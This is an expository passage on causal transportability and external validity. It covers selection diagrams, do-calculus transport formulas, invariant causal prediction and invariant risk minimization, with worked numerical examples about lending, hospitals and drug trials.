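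Imbens took the firmer position that a study without strong internal validity has little to offer a policy debate, whereas one with very limited external validity can still deserve attention. Cronbach would often have favored external validity over internal validity. Deaton and Cartwright accept the primacy of internal validity as a warning that bad trials are unlikely to generalize. But they reject the inference, which they think people often draw, that a sound result will apply elsewhere unless someone shows otherwise.

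Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel object to ranking any kind of validity above the others. In *The Necessity of Construct and External Validity for Generalized Causal Claims* (journal version 2025), they argue that economists' and political scientists' emphasis on internal validity has allowed them to neglect construct and external validity. A general causal claim has to name a cause, an effect and the conditions under which one produces the other. Without construct validity, the claim may misname the cause or effect, and without external validity, it lacks the conditions. Shadish and colleagues had answered a similar objection by saying that "something reliably caused something else" is still a finding, and can lead to research on what the two things were. Both positions can be right, because Esterling and colleagues are discussing general claims, while Shadish and colleagues are discussing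 a first step towards them.

A decision should take into account an estimate's total error for the target population. The lender's experiment on approved borrowers estimated an effect of 4 points, when the effect for all applicants was 6. Suppose a rival lends to everyone, but its staff choose whom to remind, which biases its estimate by 1 point, to 5. The rival's study has worse internal validity, but its estimate is closer to the effect for all applicants. If the staff's choices had biased it by 5 points, the experiment would have been more accurate. Neither lender can tell from its own data which case it is in, so no fixed ranking of internal and external validity will be right for every decision.

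## Deriving from a causal graph when a result carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, left less to the analyst's judgement than Campbell's tradition does. The analyst still has to specify where two populations may differ in their causes and effects, but can then derive mathematically whether an experimental result carries over and with what adjustment.

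Pearl and Bareinboim wanted "licensing assumptions", conditions that guarantee a result carries over if they are true, rather than more threats to validity. In their 2014 paper, they suggested that researchers prefer listing threats because it looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites critics to think of ways it could fail. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The complaint is less fair to statisticians who use weighting, since they do state their assumption, ignorability. But they usually have to judge it directly, and most people find it hard to say whether potential outcomes are independent of selection given twelve variables. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to derive such independences from simpler claims about what causes what.

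### Selection diagrams

In a causal graph, each variable has a mechanism, a function that sets its value from its direct causes and some unrecorded influences. A selection diagram is the graph that two populations share, plus nodes labelled S. The analyst draws an arrow from an S node to every variable whose mechanism or unrecorded influences might differ between the populations.

Suppose researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York. If the only S node in the diagram points to age, the analyst allows the age distributions of the two cities to differ. Because no S node points to the outcome, the analyst also assumes that people of the same age would respond to treatment the same way in both cities.

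Adding an S node to the diagram only allows for a possible difference between the two cities, so it cannot make the diagram false. Leaving one out means assuming that there is no such difference, and whatever the analyst derives depends on assumptions of this kind. An analyst unwilling to make any such assumption has to attach an S node to every variable. The Los Angeles trial is then useless, and the analyst has to estimate the effect in New York from data collected there.

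These nodes are different from the selection indicator of earlier sections, although both are labeled S. A selection indicator has arrows pointing into it, because people's traits determine who enters the data. Bareinboim and Pearl separately studied how to recover from that kind of biased sampling.

### Separating the experiment from the target

The analyst has experimental and observational data from the source but only observational data from the target. A causal effect in the target is transportable if every model that fits the selection diagram and these data gives it the same value. This applies the earlier definition of identification to two populations.

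An asterisk marks the target, so the effect in New York is P\*(y|do(x)). Selection diagrams write this as P(y|do(x), s\*), where s\* is the value of S that stands for New York. Because the expression contains both a do and s\*, it describes an experiment in New York that nobody has run. The Los Angeles trial can supply terms with a do but no s\*, and ordinary New York records can supply terms with s\* but no do. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) explains that the aim is to rewrite the expression until no term contains both.

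The do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, has three rules for doing this. Each depends on whether two variables are independent in the graph, meaning that every path between them is blocked. Holding a variable fixed blocks any path through it, unless it is a collider on that path. A collider blocks a path by itself, but holding it or one of its effects fixed opens the path.

- Rule 1 drops an observation: P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w) if Y is independent of Z given X and W after removing the arrows into X.
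- Rule 2 replaces an action with an observation: P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w) if Y is independent of Z given X and W after removing the arrows into X and out of Z.
- Rule 3 drops an action: P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w) if Y is independent of Z given X and W after removing the arrows into X and into Z. (Arrows into any part of Z that affects W stay.)

### Age

Suppose the Los Angeles trial finds that treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 among young people and 0.30 among old people. In Los Angeles 30% of people are old, so the average effect is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. In New York 60% are old, and the only S node points to age. Writing z for age, the derivation is

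P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z, s\*) · P(z|do(x), s\*)

= Σ P(y|do(x), z) · P\*(z)

where the sums run over the age groups. Rule 1 removes s\* from the first factor, because holding age fixed blocks the only path from S to recovery. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second, because treatment does not change anyone's age. The effect in New York is therefore 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22.

The last line is a transport formula, which combines experimental results from the source with observations from the target. Demographers have used this one for more than a century under the name standardization, and it gives the same answer as weighting the trial by age. Pearl and Bareinboim added a test of when it is valid. The formula holds for any set of recorded variables that treatment does not affect and that blocks every path from S to the outcome after the arrows into treatment are removed from the graph.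 They call a set that blocks these paths S-admissible.

The test also shows that some differences are harmless. If New Yorkers differ only in being more inclined to seek treatment, the S node points to treatment, and removing the arrows into treatment disconnects S from the outcome. The Los Angeles result then applies to New York without adjustment.

### Language skill

Suppose nobody recorded age, but both cities recorded language skill. In Los Angeles 40% of people have good language skills, and the trial finds an effect of 0.22 among them and 0.12 among everyone else, so the average effect there is again 0.16. In New York 57% have good language skills. At least three situations would produce these figures.

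| Situation | Effect in New York | Correct adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Skill itself changes how people respond to treatment | 0.18 | Reweight by skill |
| Skill is only a sign of age, and New Yorkers acquire it younger | 0.16 | None |
| Skill is only a sign of age, and New Yorkers are older | 0.22 | Reweight by age, which nobody recorded |

(The last two rows assume that, in Los Angeles, 60% of people with good skills are old and 10% of the others are. In the last row, 60% of New Yorkers are old, as before.)

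Weighting by skill always gives 0.18, which is correct only if skill itself changes the effect. If the cities differ only in that New Yorkers learn earlier, the unweighted result was already correct and weighting introduces an error. In that case, the effect among people with good skills differs between the cities because more of those people are young in New York, but the average effect is the same.

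Pearl and Bareinboim write that the age formula may be needed if New Yorkers are older. That formula would give the right answer only if z is age. When the analyst has recorded only skill, the path from S through age to recovery stays open, so weighting by skill is not justified by their test. Weighting by skill moves the estimate in the right direction, from 0.16 to 0.18, but leaves it well short of 0.22.

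Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one. To determine which row of the table is true, the analyst has to know how people in the two cities come to have good language skills, which can't be learned from larger samples of the same variables.

### A biomarker on the causal path

In the remaining example, treatment affects the recorded variable. Pearl and Bareinboim had in mind surrogate endpoints, which researchers measure in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. If a trial shows that cholesterol is a good surrogate for heart disease, companies will sell other products that lower it, so a few years later people's cholesterol may respond differently to the original drug. The two populations can therefore be the same city at two times.

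In the two-city example, suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol and partly in other ways. The only S node points to cholesterol, because the drug may lower it less in New York. Doctors tend to prescribe the drug to people with chest pain, who have more heart attacks anyway, so New York's records alone would give a misleading estimate of the drug's effect.

| | Share with low cholesterol, Los Angeles | Share with low cholesterol, New York | Heart attack risk if cholesterol is low | Heart attack risk if it is high |
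|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 80% | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| Without the drug | 40% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

The risks come from the Los Angeles trial. In Los Angeles the drug cuts the overall risk from 16% to 7%, or by 9 percentage points. For New York the correct formula is

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) · P\*(z|x)

where z is cholesterol. The difference from the age formula is that each treatment group has its own weights. With the drug the risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%, and without it the risk is 16%, so the drug would cut the risk by 7 points.

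The age formula would apply the same cholesterol distribution to people with and without the drug, so it would leave out the part of the benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol. It would give a reduction of 5 points whatever that distribution was.

The new formula takes P\*(z|x) from ordinary New York records, so it requires that no unrecorded cause affect both cholesterol and who takes the drug. If people with better diets were more likely to take it, some of the 60% with low cholesterol would have it because of their diet. The cities could then have different values of P(z|x) even if the drug lowered cholesterol equally in both, and comparing the records would not show why.

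### When no formula exists

The smallest diagram that rules out transport has a treatment, an outcome, an unrecorded cause of both, and an S node pointing to the outcome. Under this diagram, the available data do not determine the effect in New York. New York's records would be enough to estimate it if there were no unrecorded cause, and the Los Angeles result would apply directly if there were no S node.

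Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, proved this by building two models that match on everything the analyst can observe but differ in the effect. Their models are binary equations, which can be retold as a story. Half of all patients are type A and half are type B. Doctors in both cities can tell the types apart, though they don't record them, and give a drug to every type A patient and no type B patient. In Los Angeles, type A patients stay well only with the drug, and type B patients only without it. Nobody there falls ill in ordinary care, but half the patients in each arm of a randomized trial do. In New York, everyone falls ill in ordinary care.

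There are two explanations for New York. Perhaps the drug harms type A patients there and going without it harms type B patients, so that the doctors always choose wrongly. Giving everyone the drug would then leave 50% ill. Or perhaps everyone in New York falls ill whatever the treatment, in which case giving everyone the drug would leave 100% ill. The Los Angeles trial and the records of both cities are identical under the two explanations, so no formula based on them can give the right answer under both. (The printed proof attaches the two figures to the wrong models in its last step, but its truth table has them the right way round.)

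The same structure can appear one step earlier on the causal path, with the S node pointing to a mediator rather than the outcome. If diet affects both cholesterol and who takes the drug, and cholesterol responds differently to the drug in New York, the drug's effect on heart attacks is again not transportable.

### Complete procedures

Pearl and Bareinboim's 2011 paper included a step-by-step procedure for finding transport formulas, but it missed some. Their 2012 paper gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a formula to exist. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) set out the full algorithm. It breaks the target effect into factors, one for each group of variables linked by unrecorded common causes. It then checks whether the source experiment or the target's observational data can supply each factor. If neither can,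 the algorithm stops. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the diagram then contains a structure called an s-hedge, which always allows two conflicting models like those in the story to be built.

The algorithm is therefore complete, meaning that if it fails to find a transport formula, none exists. The three rules of the do-calculus, together with ordinary probability algebra, are also provably enough to derive every transport formula.

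Some formulas would be hard to guess. For one diagram with two S nodes and seven other variables, the formula is

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · Σ_w P\*(z|w) · Σ_t P(w|do(x), t) · P\*(t)

Researchers can use the diagram to plan a study before collecting any data. The trial and the survey of the target population must both record t, w and z, but neither needs to measure the other two variables.

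Completeness is relative to the assumptions in the diagram, which do not specify the shape of any relation. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, since any variable might change the effect of any other. If an analyst also assumes that effects add up without interacting, more results will carry over. The theorems also assume unlimited data, so a valid formula can still give a very imprecise estimate in a real study.

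### Combining several studies

Researchers often have several studies from different places, which they usually pool by meta-analysis. Pearl objected that meta-analysis mostly takes weighted averages and so amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". With a selection diagram for each study, an analyst can use only the part of each that carries over.

In one version of the earlier case, diet affects both cholesterol and who takes the drug, but it affects heart attacks only through cholesterol. Los Angeles differs from New York only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, so its trial can supply the heart attack risk at each cholesterol level. Chicago differs from New York only in what causes heart attacks, so a trial there can supply the drug's effect on cholesterol. Together, the two trials are enough to find the drug's effect on heart attacks in New York, but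 neither is enough alone, even with New York's own records.

Bareinboim and Pearl extended the theory to several sources in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, and in other work they considered sources where researchers can run only some experiments. In *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, they combined the two extensions and proved that the algorithm and the do-calculus are complete for that problem too.

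Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, treated transport, or carrying a result to another population, as one of four tasks in a single framework. The other three are estimating an effect from observational data, estimating it from an experiment on a different variable, and correcting for a biased sample. In each task the analyst writes down what the data describe and what quantity is wanted, then uses the graph to try to derive the second from the first. This simplifies the field, since researchers had mostly studied these problems separately.

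### Ranges for effects that do not carry over

Data can still put bounds on an effect that is not transportable. In the two-city example, New York's records show that half of all patients took the drug and fell ill, so giving it to everyone would leave between 50% and 100% ill. This is Manski's worst-case range. The two models in the proof lie at its ends, so the Los Angeles trial does not narrow it. In other diagrams, the source data do narrow the range.

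*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025; first appeared in 2024) presents a general method for finding such limits. The method searches all the models that fit both the source data and the selection diagram for the one that gives the highest value of the target quantity, which may be a prediction model's error rate in a place that has no data yet.

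To make the search possible, the method replaces the unrecorded causes with a finite list of response types. A yes-or-no treatment and outcome give four types: the outcome always happens, never happens, happens only with treatment, or happens only without it. Wherever the diagram has no S node, the source and target must have the same mix of types. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to represent the mechanisms. In a simulation in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), limits of this kind improved predictions when target data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the target sample grew.

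*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) applies causal abstraction, a theory of how a detailed causal model relates to a coarser one, to two models at the same level of detail, one for the source and one for the target. The aim is to find a single map that turns the results of every experiment in the source into those of the same experiment in the target, changing only the variables whose mechanisms differ. If an exact map exists, all the effects carry over at once. Requiring such a map is stricter than requiring transportability, because each effect may have its own formula even when no single map works for all of them.

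If there is no exact map, the method finds the best approximate one and uses its error to calculate an interval for each effect. This requires no transport formula and no data from the target, but the analyst must first set a limit on how far the mechanisms may have shifted. In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect once the limit was large enough to cover the actual shift. An analyst with no target data would not know how large that shift is. Choosing Λ in the sensitivity models for trials presents the same difficulty, but here the analyst can also state the expected direction of the shift. Doing so made the intervals several times narrower in cases where they were informative both with and without a stated direction.

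### Is the required knowledge available?

One objection is that few researchers know enough to draw a selection diagram. They need to know the causal graph, which is often in dispute, and which mechanisms are the same in a place where nobody has run an experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this is more demanding than drawing a graph for one population, and that researchers may have only part of the knowledge they need.

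Proponents of causal diagrams reply that anyone who applies a result elsewhere has to assume that some mechanisms are the same, whatever method they use and whether or not they say so. A diagram makes the assumption visible, so critics can dispute a particular missing node instead of giving general warnings. The mathematics also shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, made a similar argument against Deaton and Cartwright. He welcomed their criticism of the special status given to randomized trials but was puzzled by their alternative of combining trials with theory and other evidence. They did not explain how to tell a valid combination from an invalid one, and Pearl thought doing so required a formal language for stating what is already known.

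In the discussion that followed, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that data analysis needs outside knowledge but pointed out that causal reasoning does not remove the statistical problems of sampling and measurement. In an earlier exchange with Bareinboim, *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), Gelman had found it easier to think about such problems with multilevel models, which estimate how much a relation varies between groups and use data from all the groups to improve each group's estimate. The two approaches can complement each other. A multilevel model can estimate how much an effect varies across twenty cities, but analysts need a causal argument to decide which differences between the cities to adjust for.

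The lender's payment reminders show a limit of Pearl's argument. If the lender doesn't know that banks in the new country collect payments automatically, it will draw an S node pointing to employment but none pointing to repayment. The derivation will then be valid, but because the diagram is false, it will give the same wrong answer as weighting by employment.

If the lender does know, it can add payment method to the graph with an S node pointing to it. The formula then requires the effect of reminders among people who pay automatically, and the experiment included no such people. Knowing which evidence is missing is more useful to the lender than a general warning that countries differ, but it had to learn about the banks from another source.

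Data can supply a little of this knowledge. In the simplest version of the age example, people of the same age and treatment should have the same outcomes in the ordinary records of both cities. If they do not, the diagram is wrong, but it may be wrong even if they do, because the records do not show how people who avoid treatment would have responded to it. Bareinboim and Pearl also mention causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data. These may help with other parts of the graph, but they could not have identified the right diagram in the language example, where the same data fit diagrams that lead to different formulas.

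The reply about hidden assumptions therefore seems right as a defence of stating them, and it applies equally to anyone who weights a trial by a few convenient variables, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true. A cautious analyst who adds an S node wherever a difference is conceivable will often find that nothing carries over, and will have to settle for ranges or run a new experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim's examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often researchers can draw a diagram that is both correct and sparse enough to be useful.

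## Learning relations that stay the same across environments

To draw a selection diagram, the lender must already know which mechanisms differ between countries. But if it has branches in ten cities, it can compare their records to find which relations between its variables hold in all ten. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have built prediction methods on such comparisons. They call each city, hospital or experimental condition an environment, and they look for an invariant predictor, a prediction rule whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. These methods let the analyst test whether a relation is stable, at least in the places that supplied data, instead of assuming that it is.

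### Causes and effects as inputs

Knowing which variable causes which helps an analyst predict what will stay the same across environments. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) considered one cause and one effect with no unrecorded common cause. They assumed that the mechanism, P(effect|cause), carries no information about how common each value of the cause is, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. This assumption is plausible for many natural processes. For example, the machinery that splices genetic messages may work the same way in species with very different genomes. The assumption is less plausible for lending, where a bank may change its terms when its customers' incomes change.

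In causal learning the inputs cause the label, as when the lender predicts repayment from income. P(y|x) then describes the mechanism, so it should stay fixed when P(x) changes, a situation called covariate shift. In anticausal learning the label causes the inputs, as in fraud detection, where a plan to defraud the lender affects how someone fills in the form. Here P(x|y) should stay fixed, while P(y|x) changes with the share of fraudsters.

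Suppose 80% of fraudsters and 10% of honest applicants leave out their employer's phone number. If 5% of applicants are fraudsters, 30% of the forms without a number are fraudulent. If the share of fraudsters rises to 20%, that figure becomes 67%, even though neither group has changed its behaviour. Importance weighting based on what is on the form would still give 30%. A lender that knows the new share of fraudsters can calculate the 67% with Bayes' rule.

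Researchers can disagree about the causal direction. Schölkopf and colleagues classed handwritten digit recognition as anticausal, because a writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues replied that most image classification is causal, because the labels come from people who looked at the images. The direction seems to depend on where the labels come from. If a biopsy supplies the label for an X-ray, the tumour caused the image and the problem is anticausal.

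Schölkopf and colleagues checked one implication of their assumption against other researchers' published results. Extra unlabelled inputs improve an analyst's knowledge of P(x). If the inputs cause the label (the causal case), P(x) carries no information about P(y|x), so the extra inputs should not improve predictions, but they might if the label causes the inputs (the anticausal case). Among 31 regression datasets, they classed seven as anticausal and nine as causal. Extra inputs reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets and usually made little difference in the causal ones. This fits the theory, but the datasets were few and the researchers classified them by their own judgement.

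They also considered Pearl and Bareinboim's theory "not general enough" for the kinds of stability they had in mind, such as cases where the function linking cause to effect stays the same but the unrecorded influences on the effect can change.

### Testing every set of predictors

When nobody knows which variables are causes, data from several environments can help to find them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed a method called invariant causal prediction in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It relies on an old idea in econometrics, that the relation between an outcome and its complete set of direct causes stays the same when other variables change, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome's own mechanism. In its main, linear version, the algorithm has two steps:

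1. Take every subset of the predictors, including the empty one. For each subset, test at significance level α whether one regression of Y on those variables fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
2. Report the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

Write C for the true set of direct causes and Ĉ for the set the algorithm reports. The guarantee is

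P(Ĉ ⊆ C) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the report contains no false causes. The set of true causes, C, passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the variables common to all the passing subsets must belong to C, so mistakes in the other tests cannot add a false cause.

For example, suppose several hospitals record workers' exposure to dust (X1), the damage to their lungs (Y) and a breathlessness score (X2). Dust causes lung damage, which causes breathlessness. With unlimited data and normally distributed errors, the results depend on how the hospitals differ.

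| What differs between hospitals | Subsets that pass | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | None |
| How staff score breathlessness | Empty set; dust | None |
| Dust exposure | Dust; dust and score | Dust |
| Both | Dust | Dust |

The analyst does not need to know which row applies. If the environments are too similar to identify the causes, the algorithm returns fewer causes or none. In linear models with normal errors, one extra environment can be enough to identify all the causes if it disturbs every predictor at once.

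Peters and colleagues applied the method to yeast, using 160 ordinary samples as one environment and drawing the other from 1,479 strains, each missing one gene. In one example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied much more in the altered strains, so the empty set of predictors failed. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity no longer differed significantly between the environments, so the set containing only YPL273W passed.

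The method is conservative. In simulations covering 100 settings, it reported a false cause no more than about 5% of the time, while the error rates of all six rival methods reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that relies on non-normal errors.

The analyst no longer has to draw the selection diagram or place its S nodes, but must still assume that no S node points to Y. The standard version also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both Y and its causes. If these assumptions fail, often no subset passes and the algorithm reports nothing, which is harmless, but sometimes a wrong subset passes. Peters and colleagues proved that under some conditions the algorithm will still report only direct or indirect causes of Y, with high probability.

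### From finding causes to making predictions

An analyst who only wants to predict lung damage has no reason to discard the breathlessness score when all the hospitals are alike. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) therefore keeps the tests but changes the second step, which now chooses the passing subset with the lowest prediction error on held-back data. That subset is dust and the score in the first and third rows of the table, and dust alone in the other two.

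They describe this as a weaker form of covariate shift, because only a subset of the recorded variables must have the same relation to Y everywhere. They prove that if the relation between Y and a given subset is linear and also holds in the target, the rule based on that subset has the smallest possible worst-case error. This is because the targets considered include some in which the remaining variables are useless or misleading, so any rule that relies on them can do worse.

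The worst case may be the wrong criterion for someone who expects ordinary conditions. Suppose the effect of lung damage on the score varies randomly between hospitals. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues showed that if this effect averages zero, predicting from dust alone also does better on average than a regression on the pooled data. If the effect is usually positive, the pooled regression may do better unless the effect varies a lot between hospitals.

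The analyst also has to assume that a relation that held in every source environment will hold in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that the source data cannot test this, and think nothing useful can be proved about unseen environments without some such assumption. The third row of the table shows how the assumption can fail. Every hospital in the data scores breathlessness the same way, so the rule uses the score and will fail at a new hospital that scores it differently.

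Another problem is that the test has little power in small samples, so unstable subsets can pass. In invariant causal prediction, extra passing subsets can only shorten the list of reported causes. When the goal is to predict outcomes instead, the analyst may well choose an unstable subset that passes, since unstable variables often predict well in the source. The predictive method therefore lacks much of the original method's protection against error.

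Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, use data from the target to reduce this danger. They assume that the analyst has data on every variable in the target except Y. Their example uses three blood measurements in mice, which form the same causal chain as dust, damage and breathlessness. A drug changes the first and third measurements, and the task is to predict the second in treated mice. The third measurement is a better predictor than the first in untreated mice, but the drug makes it badly misleading, so predictions from the first are much more accurate in treated mice.

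To avoid the misleading variable, the method uses all the data to infer which causal graphs are possible and rejects predictors whose relation to Y might differ in the target. In the hospital example, a new hospital's records might show different breathlessness scores among workers with the same dust exposure. If nothing about the new hospital affects lung damage directly, the scoring must have changed, so the score is unsafe to use.

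Magliacane and colleagues contrast this with Bareinboim and Pearl's approach, in which the analyst knows the graph and which variables the change affects. Like Bareinboim and Pearl, they mark the change of population with a variable and use independences to decide what carries over. They do not require a complete diagram, but they assume that the change has no direct effect on Y, which they call a strong assumption. It is reasonable in some experiments. For example, deleting one gene should directly affect only that gene's activity.

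### Predictors derived from a selection diagram

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, used selection diagrams to predict outcomes instead of causal effects. In their example, a hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes the pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so an S node points to aspirin.

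No set of recorded variables gives a stable prediction in this example. Aspirin is a collider, because both smoking and the hospital's habits affect it. Conditioning on aspirin, or on pain, which aspirin affects, opens a path from the S node through smoking to cancer. A method that only selects variables would therefore have to leave out both and give every patient the same probability of cancer.

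Subbaswamy and colleagues instead calculate the probability of cancer as if somebody had set each patient's aspirin use from outside. This removes the arrows into aspirin, including the one from the S node:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, and that 80% of patients with cancer smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Among patients taking aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it have chest pain. The two products in the formula are 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for cancer and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for no cancer, so the estimated chance of cancer for a patient who has chest pain despite taking aspirin is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.045), or about 47%.

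If doctors at one hospital give aspirin to 60% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers, the true figure for such patients is 69%, because taking aspirin is a sign of smoking. An ordinary model trained there would learn 69%. It would be wrong in a hospital that prescribed aspirin equally to smokers and nonsmokers, where the true figure is 47%. The stable rule gives 47% in both hospitals, so its answer is too low in the first. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. Ordinary regression was more accurate in and near the training environments, while the stable rule was more accurate far from them.

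Their method, graph surgery, searches the possible formulas of this kind and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-back source data. They proved that if the search fails, no stable formula of this kind exists, and that the search succeeds in more cases than methods that only select variables. It can even work when an S node points to the outcome. For example, if the share of patients with cancer might also differ between hospitals, the method leaves out P(cancer) and relies on how well each diagnosis explains the pain.

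This method uses more of transportability theory than the others here, including its diagrams and its algorithms for deriving causal quantities. It doesn't use target data or the formulas that adjust a result to a particular place, because the developers may not know where hospitals will use the model. Drawing a correct diagram is still difficult. Subbaswamy and colleagues had to guess the diagram when they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, holding out one season at a time as the target. Their method had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests and the highest in two.

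### Invariant risk minimization

All of these methods need variables that could plausibly be causes or effects. This is a problem for images, since one pixel does not cause another in any useful sense. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network trained on these photographs may classify the landscape instead of the animal and fail to recognize a cow at the beach. If 80% of cows are on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow.

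Invariant risk minimization is meant to use such clues while the network learns its own features. Let Φ be a function that turns the inputs into features, w a rule that turns features into predictions, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. The objective is

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), such that w minimizes Rᵉ(·∘Φ) in every environment e

So the features must be ones for which the same final rule is the best possible in each environment. Checking this exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for every environment at each step of training. The practical version lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1:

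minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the model is penalized. λ sets how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy.

The paper's first example has the same structure as the hospital example:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

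X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The environments differ in σ². Least-squares regression gives these weights:

| Variables used | σ² = 1 | σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | 2/3 | 20/21 |
| Both | 1/2 on X1, 1/2 on X2 | 1/11 on X1, 10/11 on X2 |

Only the rule that uses X1 alone is the same in both environments. When the rule uses both variables, the weight on X2 is σ²/(σ² + 1), so it grows as X1 predicts Y less precisely.

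The penalty detects this. For the rule ½X1 + ½X2, the slope is zero when σ² is 1 but −4.5 when σ² is 10, so the penalty is 20.25 times λ. Only two linear rules have zero penalty in both environments. One predicts Y from X1 alone, and the other always predicts zero, which gives a larger error term.

Using only the stable predictor, X1, again gives larger errors when conditions are close to those in the training data. When σ² is 10, the mean squared error is 10 for X1 alone and about 0.9 for the best rule that uses both variables. The two-variable rule does worse than X1 alone only if conditions change enough. If σ² falls to 0.1, for instance, the same rule has an error of about 0.83, compared with 0.1 for X1 alone. If a broken instrument makes X2 enormous, the two-variable rule's error can grow without limit.

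Invariant causal prediction would reject even X1 in this example, because the size of the errors in Y differs between environments. Invariant risk minimization requires only that the best prediction stay the same, so it allows the kind of change that Schölkopf and colleagues thought selection diagrams could not express.

Arjovsky and colleagues drew on the idea from causal theory that interventions leave some mechanisms unchanged, but they cite none of the papers on transportability. Their method uses no causal diagram, S nodes or formula for adjusting to a known target. They argue that some stable laws do not fit a causal graph. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature under many conditions without making any one of them the cause.

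Without a diagram, the guarantee depends on having enough training environments that are sufficiently varied. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that under this condition, relations that are stable in the training environments are also stable in all the environments they consider. If ten inputs are reduced to five independent features, for example, the proof requires more than seven training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks, though they often found two environments sufficient in practice.

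"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested the nonlinear case on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels were changed at random, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. Each image was then coloured red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

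| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relied mainly on colour, so it did far worse than guessing when the pattern reversed. Invariant risk minimization recovered most of the lost accuracy using only the difference between 80% and 90%. But the experiment suited the method unusually well, because shape determined the label and the label determined the colour, as in the example with X1 and X2. Later tests on other data were much less favourable.

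## How fields use "selection bias", "confounding" and "shift" differently

Researchers in two fields can disagree about whether a loan book has selection bias, even when they agree on the facts, because they define the term differently. In their survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) use "individual selection bias" for cases where P(x) differs between source and target but P(y|x) does not, which is the definition of covariate shift. This covers case A of the lending example, where approval depended only on employment, but not case B, where a loan officer also relied on an unrecorded impression. Many economists would reserve "selection bias" for case B, because in case A a regression of repayment on employment gives the right answer for all applicants.

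Economists also use "selection bias" for two problems. Heckman's 1977 paper was about who enters the data. In *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research*, Björk, Nilsson and colleagues (2020) describe a 1996 paper in which Heckman and three co-authors studied who enters a social programme. Heckman's group attributed part of the difference between participants and others to recorded traits and a lack of overlap, and called only the remainder selection bias. When doctors choose treatments according to how ill their patients are, epidemiologists sometimes call the problem "confounding by indication", while economists and statisticians would call it "selection bias".

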